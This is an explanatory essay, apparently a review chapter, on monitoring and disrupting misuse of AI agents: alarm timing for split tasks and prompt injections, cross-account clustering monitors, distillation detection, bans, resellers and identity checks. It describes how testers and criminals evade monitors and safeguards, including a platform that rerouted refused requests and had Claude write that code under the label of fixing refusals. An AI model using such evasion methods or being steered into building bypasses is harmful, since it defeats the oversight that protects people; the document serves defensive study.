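A classifier for chat mostly has to decide whether a conversation is harmful. When an agent works through dozens of steps, the timing of the alarm also matters, because even a correct alarm is too late if the agent has already emailed stolen passwords to a thief.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups at Oxford on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. The transcripts cover two kinds of attack. In a split task, the user divides a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it.

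For each harmful transcript, Pramod and colleagues marked a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the passwords it has collected to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit if its first alarm comes between those two points. An alarm at message 71 counts as a failure because the agent has already sent the passwords. So does an alarm at message 1, because the agent has done nothing harmful yet and the monitor would be interrupting what looks like ordinary work.

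Most earlier studies ignored timing and often reported AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The table below compares AUC with the share of harmful transcripts in which the first alarm fell inside the window, for three of the monitors. Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts when they measured timing.

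| What the monitor judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: alarm in window | Injections: AUC | Injections: alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | No setting within the limit |
| The agent's latest action, given the history | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Suspicious passages picked out by a first check | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The monitor that judged the whole conversation did well on split tasks but performed close to chance on injections. Monitors that focused on the agent's actions handled both. This favours monitoring what an agent does over judging how the messages it receives sound, whoever wrote them.

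On split tasks, however, even the best monitor raised its first alarm inside the window only half the time, although it could flag 93% of the harmful transcripts at some point. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, and an early alarm on a real attack can still stop it. Pramod and colleagues examined five monitors whose scores would have risen by 14 to 27 percentage points if they had received credit for alarms up to four messages before the window.

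Early alarms are still a weakness, because the monitor has often reacted to preparation that might have led to nothing. In one of the 21 early alarms that the researchers inspected, the conversation contained nothing harmful up to that point. A soldier who halts a convoy because of harmless rubbish may save it from a bomb further on, but only by luck, which is not a reliable defence. A provider also needs better grounds than a false alarm to end a customer's session.

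The benchmark's scores are uncertain for several reasons. A single language model wrote the agents' side of every transcript, and other models decided where the harm began in the split tasks. When two of them labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time, so the edges of the window are imprecise. Pramod and colleagues also picked the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test data. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered the scores on split tasks by about 12 points on average. The 10% limit on false alarms is also far higher than the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's final system refused, even allowing for the many exchanges in each transcript. The benchmark does not test monitors against someone trying to evade them.

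Monitors that focused on actions also raised alarms when an agent refused to take the first harmful step, in 28% to 48% of such cases with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did no harm. That is fair if an alarm ends the session, since there is nothing left to stop. But a provider deciding whether to trust an account would want to know that its owner had asked for help with fraud, just as an examiner could learn from a bomb that never went off.

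## A monitor that links conversations across accounts

Pramod and colleagues studied split tasks that each took place within one conversation, so a monitor that read the whole transcript had all the evidence. But a person with several accounts can divide a task among them. The requests from each account are then ones that a programmer or security tester might make, and no single conversation justifies a refusal.

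### A task spread over several accounts

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who used ChatGPT in his preparations before setting off a vehicle-borne IED outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. One of his questions was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which plenty of people ask for ordinary reasons.

The first response was a monitor with a memory for each account. It scores every request and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old they are. A language model rereads them when a new request arrives. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one.

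That design works only if the provider knows which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could switch accounts, but they point out that this takes money and effort, because each new account may need its own payment method or identity check. They add that frequent switching may look odd.

In May 2026 the same group published a monitor that can link requests without knowing who owns the accounts. To test it, the researchers built an attack that spread one hacking task over many separate conversations. A standard monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks. The method also helped a weak model, which solved none of ten hacking exercises on its own but solved 37% to 40% of them when it could pass parts of the work to a stronger model.

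### From one request to a suspicious cluster

The new monitor is "stateful", which means that it keeps a record between requests, and "online", which means that it works as the traffic arrives. It handles a request in five steps:

1. A small language model reads the request in its conversation and scores how harmful it looks. A standard monitor stops here.
2. A second model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
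3. The monitor compares this vector with the average vector of each cluster, a group of similar earlier requests, and assigns the request to the closest.
4. The cluster stores its most suspicious transcripts with their scores, whichever accounts they came from.
5. If the request or its cluster has become suspicious enough, a language model reads the stored transcripts together and decides whether to refuse the request.

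Suppose a standard monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and eight accounts each send one request that scores 0.5. The standard monitor lets all eight through. But if the requests concern the same piece of software, they are likely to land in the same cluster. By the fifth or sixth request, the cluster may contain enough evidence to trigger a review, and the reviewing model can recognise the requests as stages of a single break-in.

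The group instructs the reviewing model to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. The model should refuse when the sessions together reveal a coherent attack, or when one session contains a concrete step such as stealing data and the surrounding activity is suspicious. It should not refuse merely because people mention software flaws or security contests. The group warns that the policy is deliberately cautious and can block legitimate defensive work.

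The monitor compares each new request with clusters of past requests. Comparing it with every past request would be more thorough, but would take more and more computation as traffic accumulated. If a service has handled a million requests that fall into 2,000 clusters, a new request needs 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. If the next million requests fall into the same clusters, it will still need only 2,000. Each comparison is simple arithmetic on two lists of numbers, which takes far less computation than having a language model read two transcripts. The monitor also avoids recalculating how every cluster relates to every other, which would take about two million comparisons for 2,000 clusters. In the group's tests, the monitor's memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

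The drawback of this saving is that an average can hide differences between the requests in a cluster, and the monitor discards most of what it reads. But keeping everything isn't necessarily better. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that span several sessions, compared language models that read a full log with one that read a small, ranked selection. When attackers rewrote their requests, only the model with the selection maintained its recall. That model also had instructions written for its format, which may explain part of its advantage.

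### More campaigns caught, and sooner

The group replayed simulated traffic through the stateful monitor and a standard one. Both used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so any difference in results should come from linking conversations rather than from a better model. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. A harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

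| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful, several settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

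With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more campaigns than the standard monitor at the same false-positive rate. The last two rows may matter more to a provider's customers, because to catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor interrupted more than twice as many harmless conversations as the stateful one.

Even the lowest rate in the table means a refusal in one of every 68 harmless conversations. On a real service, where attacks are much rarer than one conversation in 100, most of the stateful monitor's alarms would be false.

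The definition of a caught campaign is also generous, because one refusal is enough even if the attackers rephrase the request and carry on. The group therefore also measured time to detection, the number of harmful steps the attackers completed before the monitor flagged one. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the figure for the slowest cases was 25.4 steps with the stateful monitor, almost a third fewer than the 37.2 with the standard one.

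Some of that reduction may come from catching more campaigns rather than catching them sooner. The group recorded the full length of the attack as the detection time for a missed campaign, so missing fewer campaigns also improves a monitor's time. In this comparison, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and the standard one caught 68.3%. Still, the group reports that the stateful monitor flagged hacking before it reached the most harmful stages.

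The monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of user traffic, because most requests were only scored and compared with clusters. People whose requests go to the reviewing model wait longer. Many of them are likely to be security professionals, who already get a disproportionate share of wrong refusals from ordinary classifiers.

### Two months of attacks by six testers

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user names. Unlike a real attacker, they could look up the score and cluster of each request and wipe the monitor's memory of their earlier attempts.

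The testers exposed two weaknesses. First, changes of vocabulary could scatter the parts of one attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. The revised monitor therefore considers a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and made later requests in the same cluster look more suspicious than they were, which increased false positives for harmless users. The revised monitor now removes duplicates, ranks the remaining requests by suspicion and gives the reviewing model only the highest-ranked ones.

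An attacker can try to mislead the reviewing model with false evidence. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried this, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within a single conversation.

The group was surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to detect. People trying to get past a safeguard rarely succeed on the first try, so they adjust an attempt that nearly worked and try it again, often from another account. A single attempt may look like a request for debugging help, but the cluster fills up with variants of it. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, whereas within one conversation the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

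Reuse saves the attacker effort, as it does for the network intruders that Hutchins and colleagues describe. Creating a new account takes little effort, but inventing a new attack for each account takes much more. The group concedes that an attacker willing to do that work can still hide evidence from the monitor and complete part of a task.

The test may exaggerate how much attackers repeat themselves. The six testers made over 100,000 attempts on targets they chose from two existing collections of hacking exercises. Attempts on the same exercise resemble each other, whoever makes them. Criminals' attacks on unrelated companies would probably have less in common.

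### Hacking exercises in place of crime

The group had to simulate its traffic partly because real examples are hard to get. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, reports that no public labelled dataset of adversarial use exists, so Lee also generates artificial sessions. Providers hold real records but have privacy commitments to the people in them.

In many of the exercises used in place of real crimes, the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to recover hidden text. These exercises test real skills, and researchers can check whether an attempt succeeded. But they have no victim who might notice the intrusion, and they end at a fixed point. A real intruder may spend weeks inside a network and change plans along the way.

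Such exercises are also a standard way to teach computer security. If 30 students ask an AI system about the same homework exercise, their requests will be similar, somewhat suspicious and spread over 30 accounts, which is very close to the pattern the monitor looks for. The reviewing model's instructions allow for security contests, but the model would have to recognise that the requests came from a class using only a handful of excerpts, chosen because they look suspicious.

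Khilar (2026) argues in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that this kind of innocent coordination sets the limit on what a monitor can detect. The study concerns distillation, in which someone trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. A company may secretly distil a competitor's model through thousands of accounts. Khilar's monitor looks for groups of accounts whose questions are unusual in the same way. It can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than that week's most distinctive group of ordinary users. When harmless groups worked through a set of maths problems from three or ten accounts, they triggered one of the detectors in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did.

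Khilar found no usable detector when attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or less. Khilar's task is harder than the stateful monitor's, so this result is not necessarily worse than the monitor's result with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one. A request for help with hacking often looks slightly suspicious on its own, so a monitor can add up the evidence across conversations, whereas a maths question from a company that is copying a model may be identical to a student's.

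More harmless traffic also makes the stateful monitor's task harder. To catch about 85% of campaigns, it had to refuse something in roughly 3% of harmless conversations when there were ten for each harmful one, and in 4.3% when there were 100. The group reports that the stateful monitor still outperforms the standard monitor when harmless traffic becomes very large, but by less. This is probably because more innocent requests fall into the same clusters as harmful ones and take up more of the limited space in the evidence given to the reviewing model.

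### What remains when the account changes

Instead of connecting requests by meaning, the system in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) ignores what users ask for and records what they obtain. Experts first list the components that a particular kind of attack requires. The system then checks each session's answers against the list and marks the components the user has received. The marks are permanent, so harmless sessions in between don't weaken the evidence, and the system flags the user once enough components are marked.

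On 336 test scenarios, this method had a recall of 75.0%, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. A third detector, which kept the 20 most suspicious messages, reached 72.0%. When Isak and Dressman copied one session's messages 25 times, the copies crowded out other evidence, and the third detector's recall in that test fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell only from 73% to 66%. The stateful monitor's removal of duplicates should guard against this problem.

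Magnet has the opposite strengths to clustering. Rewording a request doesn't help an attacker much, because the answer still contains the component. But Magnet needs an existing list of components, which makes it a form of signature-based detection. It also keeps a separate tally for each user name, so an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts starts a new tally with each. Isak and Dressman suggest using identifiers that are harder to multiply, such as payment methods, devices and internet addresses.

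Anthropic used several of these to link accounts in real distillation campaigns. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic identified one campaign's accounts by their shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Internet addresses and request metadata, the technical information sent with each request, helped identify the companies, and in one case the metadata led to particular researchers.

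Some of these traces are harder to remove than others. A bomb maker can't change his fingerprints, and he may not notice his own habits of assembly. An AI account has no equivalent of a fingerprint. The wording of requests is closer to a habit of assembly, because it persists while the attacker finds it convenient to reuse what works, but a language model can rewrite it in seconds. Payment cards and internet addresses are harder to replace, though people can buy both. One reseller that Anthropic describes ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

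Timing patterns can persist even when the text and payment details change. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the software that decides which account sends the next request. If eight processes share 40 accounts, for example, about eight accounts are busy at any moment, and one tends to start as another finishes, which isn't how independent customers behave. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several common kinds of software. The method can fail if the operator organises the accounts differently, but doing so can cut the campaign's output by 39% to 45% where usage limits are tight.

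A monitor that reads content could supply the first accounts that the method needs. In Khilar's study of questions, too, knowing 30% of a campaign's accounts made it possible to recover 96% to 100% of them, although the test used thresholds and a campaign size that a provider wouldn't know. A provider may therefore do better to find a few accounts by clustering and the rest through other traces than to rely on one monitor for both.

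A link between accounts doesn't prove wrongdoing. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the timing of that work looked exactly like a campaign's.

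## Investigating and banning misuse operations

AI providers leave the judgement about linked accounts to threat intelligence teams, who try to understand a whole operation and ban every account in it. The troops who raided bomb networks could arrest people, but these teams can only remove access to the provider's own service.

### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the work as a cycle. The team detects suspicious activity, investigates what the user was doing and how, and attributes it to a person or group where the evidence allows. It then disrupts the operation by banning the accounts, and uses what it learned to strengthen the company's classifiers, policies and products. It also shares the findings with governments, other investigators and the public.

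The first lead in a misuse investigation often comes from outside the AI provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, led to the case. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a group of scammers in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service can observe scammers approaching their victims, while an AI provider mostly observes their preparation.

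The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both abuse of the company's Gemini models and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that helps organisations after a break-in. Investigators can therefore start from a victim, much as forensic examiners started from a recovered bomb. In one case they found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The attack code showed signs that an AI model had written it, though Google doesn't think the model was Gemini. Banning Gemini accounts would not have helped, so Google alerted the software's maker, and the warning may have prevented a mass attack.

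When abuse involves Gemini, Google disables the accounts, works with law enforcement where appropriate and feeds its findings into both the classifiers and the model. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several agents work together.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) adds public exposure to the list, describing the aim as to "detect, investigate, disrupt and expose" such campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation and shows why exposure can matter more than a ban. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators had set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America who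 apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These employees wrote much of the centre's published material themselves, so they could have carried on without ChatGPT. But once they knew who was paying them, they probably couldn't have done so in good faith.

Attribution also makes a ban more complete. In a separate case, Anthropic found about 70 news websites that looked independent but used the same hosting. This link led investigators to a single account and a French advertising agency. Without it, they might have treated each website as a separate small problem.

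### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It excludes banned accounts without enough detail about what the user did. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques.

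They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the parts rather than multiplying them, because multiplication would hide some worrying cases. For example, a user who has built working malware but has no known victim might score 30, 30 and 0, which gives 60 when added but zero when multiplied. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves rather than how likely the attack is to succeed.

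The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, so users weren't simply trying more techniques. Their activity shifted modestly from building tools towards work inside a victim's network, such as finding out which user accounts exist there.

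The strongest sign of high risk was lateral movement, or moving from one computer to another inside a network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, since the researchers say lateral movement is among the activities with the highest risk weight.

Two measures that investigators traditionally rely on were poor guides to risk. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for about 7% or 8% of the variation.

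The highest-risk user, a group running an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, broke into government targets in several countries and scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, which is above the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the agent carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide for itself what to do next.

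A detector that looked for accounts using unusually many techniques would therefore have flagged this group along with many much less dangerous users. Anomaly detection works only if the defender measures the right thing. The Marine in Ramadi who noticed a block that looked too perfect would have missed it if he had been counting blocks. For AI agents, the order and pace of actions may reveal more than their number, for example when an agent moves from a scan to a break-in without waiting for a person. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing signals of this kind. These signals will also produce false alarms, because legitimate security tests are becoming automated as well.

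Signatures remain useful because every recorded action fitted an existing category in ATT&CK, the catalogue that MITRE maintains. ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that directs the whole attack, and Anthropic is discussing this gap with MITRE.

The study compares banned accounts only with each other. It shows that the number of techniques is a poor way to rank attackers, but that number might still separate them from ordinary programmers quite well. The correlations might also be stronger among all misusers, including those who left too little evidence to analyse.

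### Three operations with ordinary-looking parts

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write software for guided weapons. Anthropic reports that the cell ran several instances of Claude at once and gave each a role. It hid the software's purpose and split the work so that no single session revealed it. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests.

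Anthropic found the cell during an internal investigation into suspected weapons work, banned the accounts and passed information to outside partners. By then the cell had test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, since the cell asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, but the cell had already used Claude to help build simulation tools that run without it. Unlike a bomb network that loses its builder and his skill with him, the cell kept these tools after the ban.

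The blocked requests were a useful warning. The account memory that Brown and colleagues tested would suit this pattern because it keeps suspicious requests for later review. It would help much less in the second case, where there were hardly any suspicious requests to keep.

In that case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. He asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and a browser agent compared prices for about 40 items per tender. One part of the work was a contract to build a hospital. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane.

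The purpose became clear in the briefings Claude helped him write for his director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the account, but those briefings must have been among the strongest evidence. The requests for quotes alone would not have justified a classifier blocking them. Anthropic banned the account and set up monitoring for attempts to open new ones.

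The third case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The application presented the work as civilian, but a military institute was going to carry it out. This mismatch worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

Investigators discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent the request to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned all associated accounts, worked with partners to take down its relays, and informed the other AI companies and the authorities.

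The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further. The new version routinely sent biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developers described it as a fix for unnecessary refusals.

Anthropic stresses that the people in its biological cases are working scientists and doesn't accuse them of intending harm. The ban didn't stop the platform from using Claude. The classifier worked better, since the operator rebuilt his system to avoid it, but he then sent the sensitive requests to other companies' models.

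### Resellers, account farms and stolen keys

The platform could return so quickly partly because a banned operator can buy new access to AI models from resellers. The resellers get it from account farms that register fake customers in bulk, or from thieves who steal it from real customers.

Account farms automate registration with software that, according to Google, creates premium accounts, passes the checks meant to stop bots, and cancels the subscriptions straight away. Other software pools accounts from several AI companies behind one address, so that a ban on one account barely interrupts the work. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba and that were being used to copy Claude's abilities. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

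Free credit helps pay for misuse operations. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who exploit trial credits and hijack other people's accounts to resell access at a profit. Okta, the identity-security company where Kirk works, examined one seller of cheap access to Claude. It thinks the seller's supply probably came from fraudulent registrations with Amazon's cloud service, which was offering new customers $100 in credit and another $100 for completing certain activities.

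Thieves look for API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and identify which customer to charge. Companies sometimes leave these keys exposed in public code or mobile apps. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and a group of extortionists who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thief uses the model for free and can sell the key, while his activity appears under the owner's name.

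A provider can look for signs that a key has been stolen by comparing its current use with the owner's past use, as telephone companies did with their customers' calls. The hacker in Anthropic's case tried to counter this by rotating between keys and blending in with each owner's traffic.

Resellers cause the opposite problem, because one account may serve many people. Anthropic found one relay account with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that keeps a memory for each account would mix these customers' requests and might attribute one customer's request to all of them. Customers also take a risk. One group sold "discounted Claude" that was really another model, stole its customers' Anthropic credentials and sold those to other resellers.

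A provider can act against this market at several points, with different effects:

| Action | What it achieves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a stolen key | Ends the thief's free use and his cover | His other keys, and any leak that exposed this one |
| Banning one account | Removes its access and unused credit | The rest of the pool |
| Banning a reseller's whole pool | Cuts off all its customers, including any whom investigators had not identified | Other resellers |
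| Restricting free credit and automated sign-ups | Makes every new account more expensive | Stolen keys |
| Checking identity | Means each replacement account needs another person's identity | Stolen keys and borrowed identities |

The timing of bans matters as much as the number of accounts banned. Suppose a reseller spends $10 to create an account with $100 of free credit, and sells that credit at half price. If the account lasts until the credit runs out, he makes a $40 profit. If the provider closes it after he has sold a tenth of the credit, he has taken in only $5 and lost $5 overall. A provider could ban every one of his accounts and he would still profit if each ban came after he had sold most of the credit.

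Making each account more expensive also works. If an identity check raised the cost of an account to $60, the reseller would lose $10 on every account, even without a ban. JIEDDO similarly aimed to make bombing more expensive, but a provider is better placed to raise costs because it controls the sign-up process and the free credit.

### Identity checks and trusted access

Anthropic's systems can require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail to provide it. This spares most customers the inconvenience, but it works only on accounts that have already raised suspicion.

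Criminals have also learned to get past identity checks elsewhere. One group in Anthropic's report automated this on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and tricked real people into completing genuine checks before taking over their verified sessions. A check at sign-up also doesn't stop someone from using stolen keys, because the keys belong to legitimate customers.

Trusted-access programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak are stricter because they reserve the riskiest capabilities for approved users. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders continue work that an attacker might also do.

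Anthropic argues that advanced biology needs the same arrangement, because only trusted-user programmes can offer these capabilities safely. In two of its cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the classifier mostly didn't interfere. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, whereas this research could lead to new medicines as well as new poisons, and a classifier can't identify which the researcher intends.

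That conclusion may be right, but credentials are also weak evidence of intent. Many of the virologists on the reseller's platform worked at real institutions and could have supplied impressive references. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so an honest applicant could pass every check and still be working for a weapons programme.

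Approved users therefore need limits and monitoring as well. OpenAI trained its GPT‑6 Cyber model to stay within the scope that a researcher sets for a task, which should stop an agent from entering systems that nobody asked it to test. This training gives less protection against an approved user who sets a dishonest scope.

Approved organisations also become targets. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked.

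### Conversations that nobody keeps

Some business customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store the content of their conversations. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want one. A classifier can in principle still block a request as it arrives, because it doesn't need a stored record. But investigators can't read earlier requests, and a monitor can't accumulate evidence from them over several weeks. Analysts who traced a bomber by running aerial footage backwards likewise depended on a recording.

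The virologists' platform used such a service to hide its users' requests. Its developers did some of their own work through ordinary accounts, which probably helped Anthropic learn as much as it did. After the ban in May, the scientists still reached Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements.

A provider could compromise by storing only the conversations that a classifier flags. That might have caught the Yemen cell, but in the procurement case there may have been almost nothing to flag. The provider could also keep the time and network address of each request without the content. This would help link accounts, but it wouldn't have revealed what the procurement manager was buying or for whom.

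Anthropic concludes that safe access to dual-use biology requires some data retention. Requiring it for every customer would take privacy away from many people to identify the few who misuse the model. Retention is easier to justify for a small set of dangerous capabilities, where customers who don't want the provider to keep records can use a less capable model.

### Sharing findings between companies

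Operators often combine several companies' models, so a provider may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a returning influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform.

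A network of more than 20 fake dating apps shows why misuse operations can be hard to detect. Anthropic found that a studio in China had used Claude to run over 4,700 invented personalities, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A second company's model suggested replies for real people the studio paid to appear on video calls, and a third model produced pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a single exchange revealed that customers thought they were paying to talk to a person. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps.

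Sharing leads between companies also limits how much misuse moves from one company's models to another's. Anthropic describes employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, who tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and gave up because of its safeguards. They switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. A warning from Anthropic could help that rival recognise them, just as WhatsApp's lead helped OpenAI.

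Sharing an operator's web address or payment card with other companies helps only until the operator replaces it, and a mistaken accusation could lock an innocent customer out of several services at once. Sometimes there is no company to warn. One operator in Anthropic's weapons cases, who was writing military targeting software, also ran a model on his own network.

### Cases that providers choose to publish

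Most of this evidence comes from providers' accounts of operations they caught and chose to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Anyone who used Claude for crime without being noticed is missing from the report, and may well have been more careful. For example, the procurement manager wrote that he was evading trade controls, and a manager who kept that out of his conversations might still have an account.

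The selection makes some reassuring results hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one distillation case. Stronger safeguards may have kept criminals away, or the criminals who used those models may have hidden their purpose better. In one of the biological cases, the classifiers confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. This supports the first explanation, but it is only one case.

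Providers also have a stake in what they publish. A report full of disrupted operations makes a company look vigilant, and the companies Anthropic accuses of copying are its competitors. Rigterink's check on drone strikes compared claims about "leaders" with an independent list, but there is no full equivalent for providers' reports. Outsiders have confirmed a few details. All Eyes on Wagner independently identified the people behind the radio operation, and in July 2026 Microsoft described the same method of attack through hotel networks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group.

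Studying a defined set of users gives better evidence than starting from a memorable case. Anthropic did this once, examining 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The result gives some idea of how much harmless work surrounds the worrying cases, but it covers only one unusual group of users.

The reports also cover bans in more detail than their effects. In its weapons cases, Anthropic counts an operation as disrupted once it has banned every account it could link to the operator. In GAO's terms, this is an output rather than an outcome. The virologists' platform would have counted as disrupted in May, days before it returned. For influence operations, Anthropic also uses a six-level scale of how far the content spread, which is closer to measuring an outcome. The French advertising agency's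 network published at least 8,913 articles but reached only the second level. Anthropic attributes this to its early intervention, but readers might have ignored the articles anyway.

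## How quickly attackers and defenders adapt

A ban or a new classifier works until the people it stops find another way. Bombers in Iraq changed triggers to get round the jammers, and the platform that resold Claude to virologists came back within days of its ban in May 2026. How long a defence lasts depends on how much the attacker loses when an attempt fails, how soon they learn why it failed, how fast a better method spreads and how fast the defender can deploy a countermeasure everywhere.

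### What a failed attempt costs and teaches

A bomber could die while carrying or placing a device, and troops who caught him in the act could shoot or arrest him. Once the bomb was in the ground, most of that danger was over. If it then failed, he lost the device and the planter's fee, about $565 by Shell and Meigs's figures. He might face further danger later if troops recovered the bomb with his fingerprints on it.

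Someone misusing an AI agent loses a few seconds when a request is refused. If they are banned, they lose the account, and how hard it is to get another depends on the provider's identity checks. An attacker using a stolen key doesn't pay even for failed attempts. Anthropic describes a criminal who switched to his victims' AI keys as soon as he obtained them.

The bomber also had to wait for a result. A device might lie in a road for days, and if it never went off, he couldn't easily tell whether a jammer, a faulty part or a search team was responsible. Attackers therefore studied the troops directly. In *Insights into IED Employment*, Amoroso, an explosive hazards specialist, writes that attackers use hoax devices to draw a response they can watch, and drone footage of real attacks to learn for the next one.

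An AI misuser sees a refusal immediately and often learns enough about the reason to try something else. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them. After Claude refused, he switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude objected to the political weighting in his scheme for scoring staff, he gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring.

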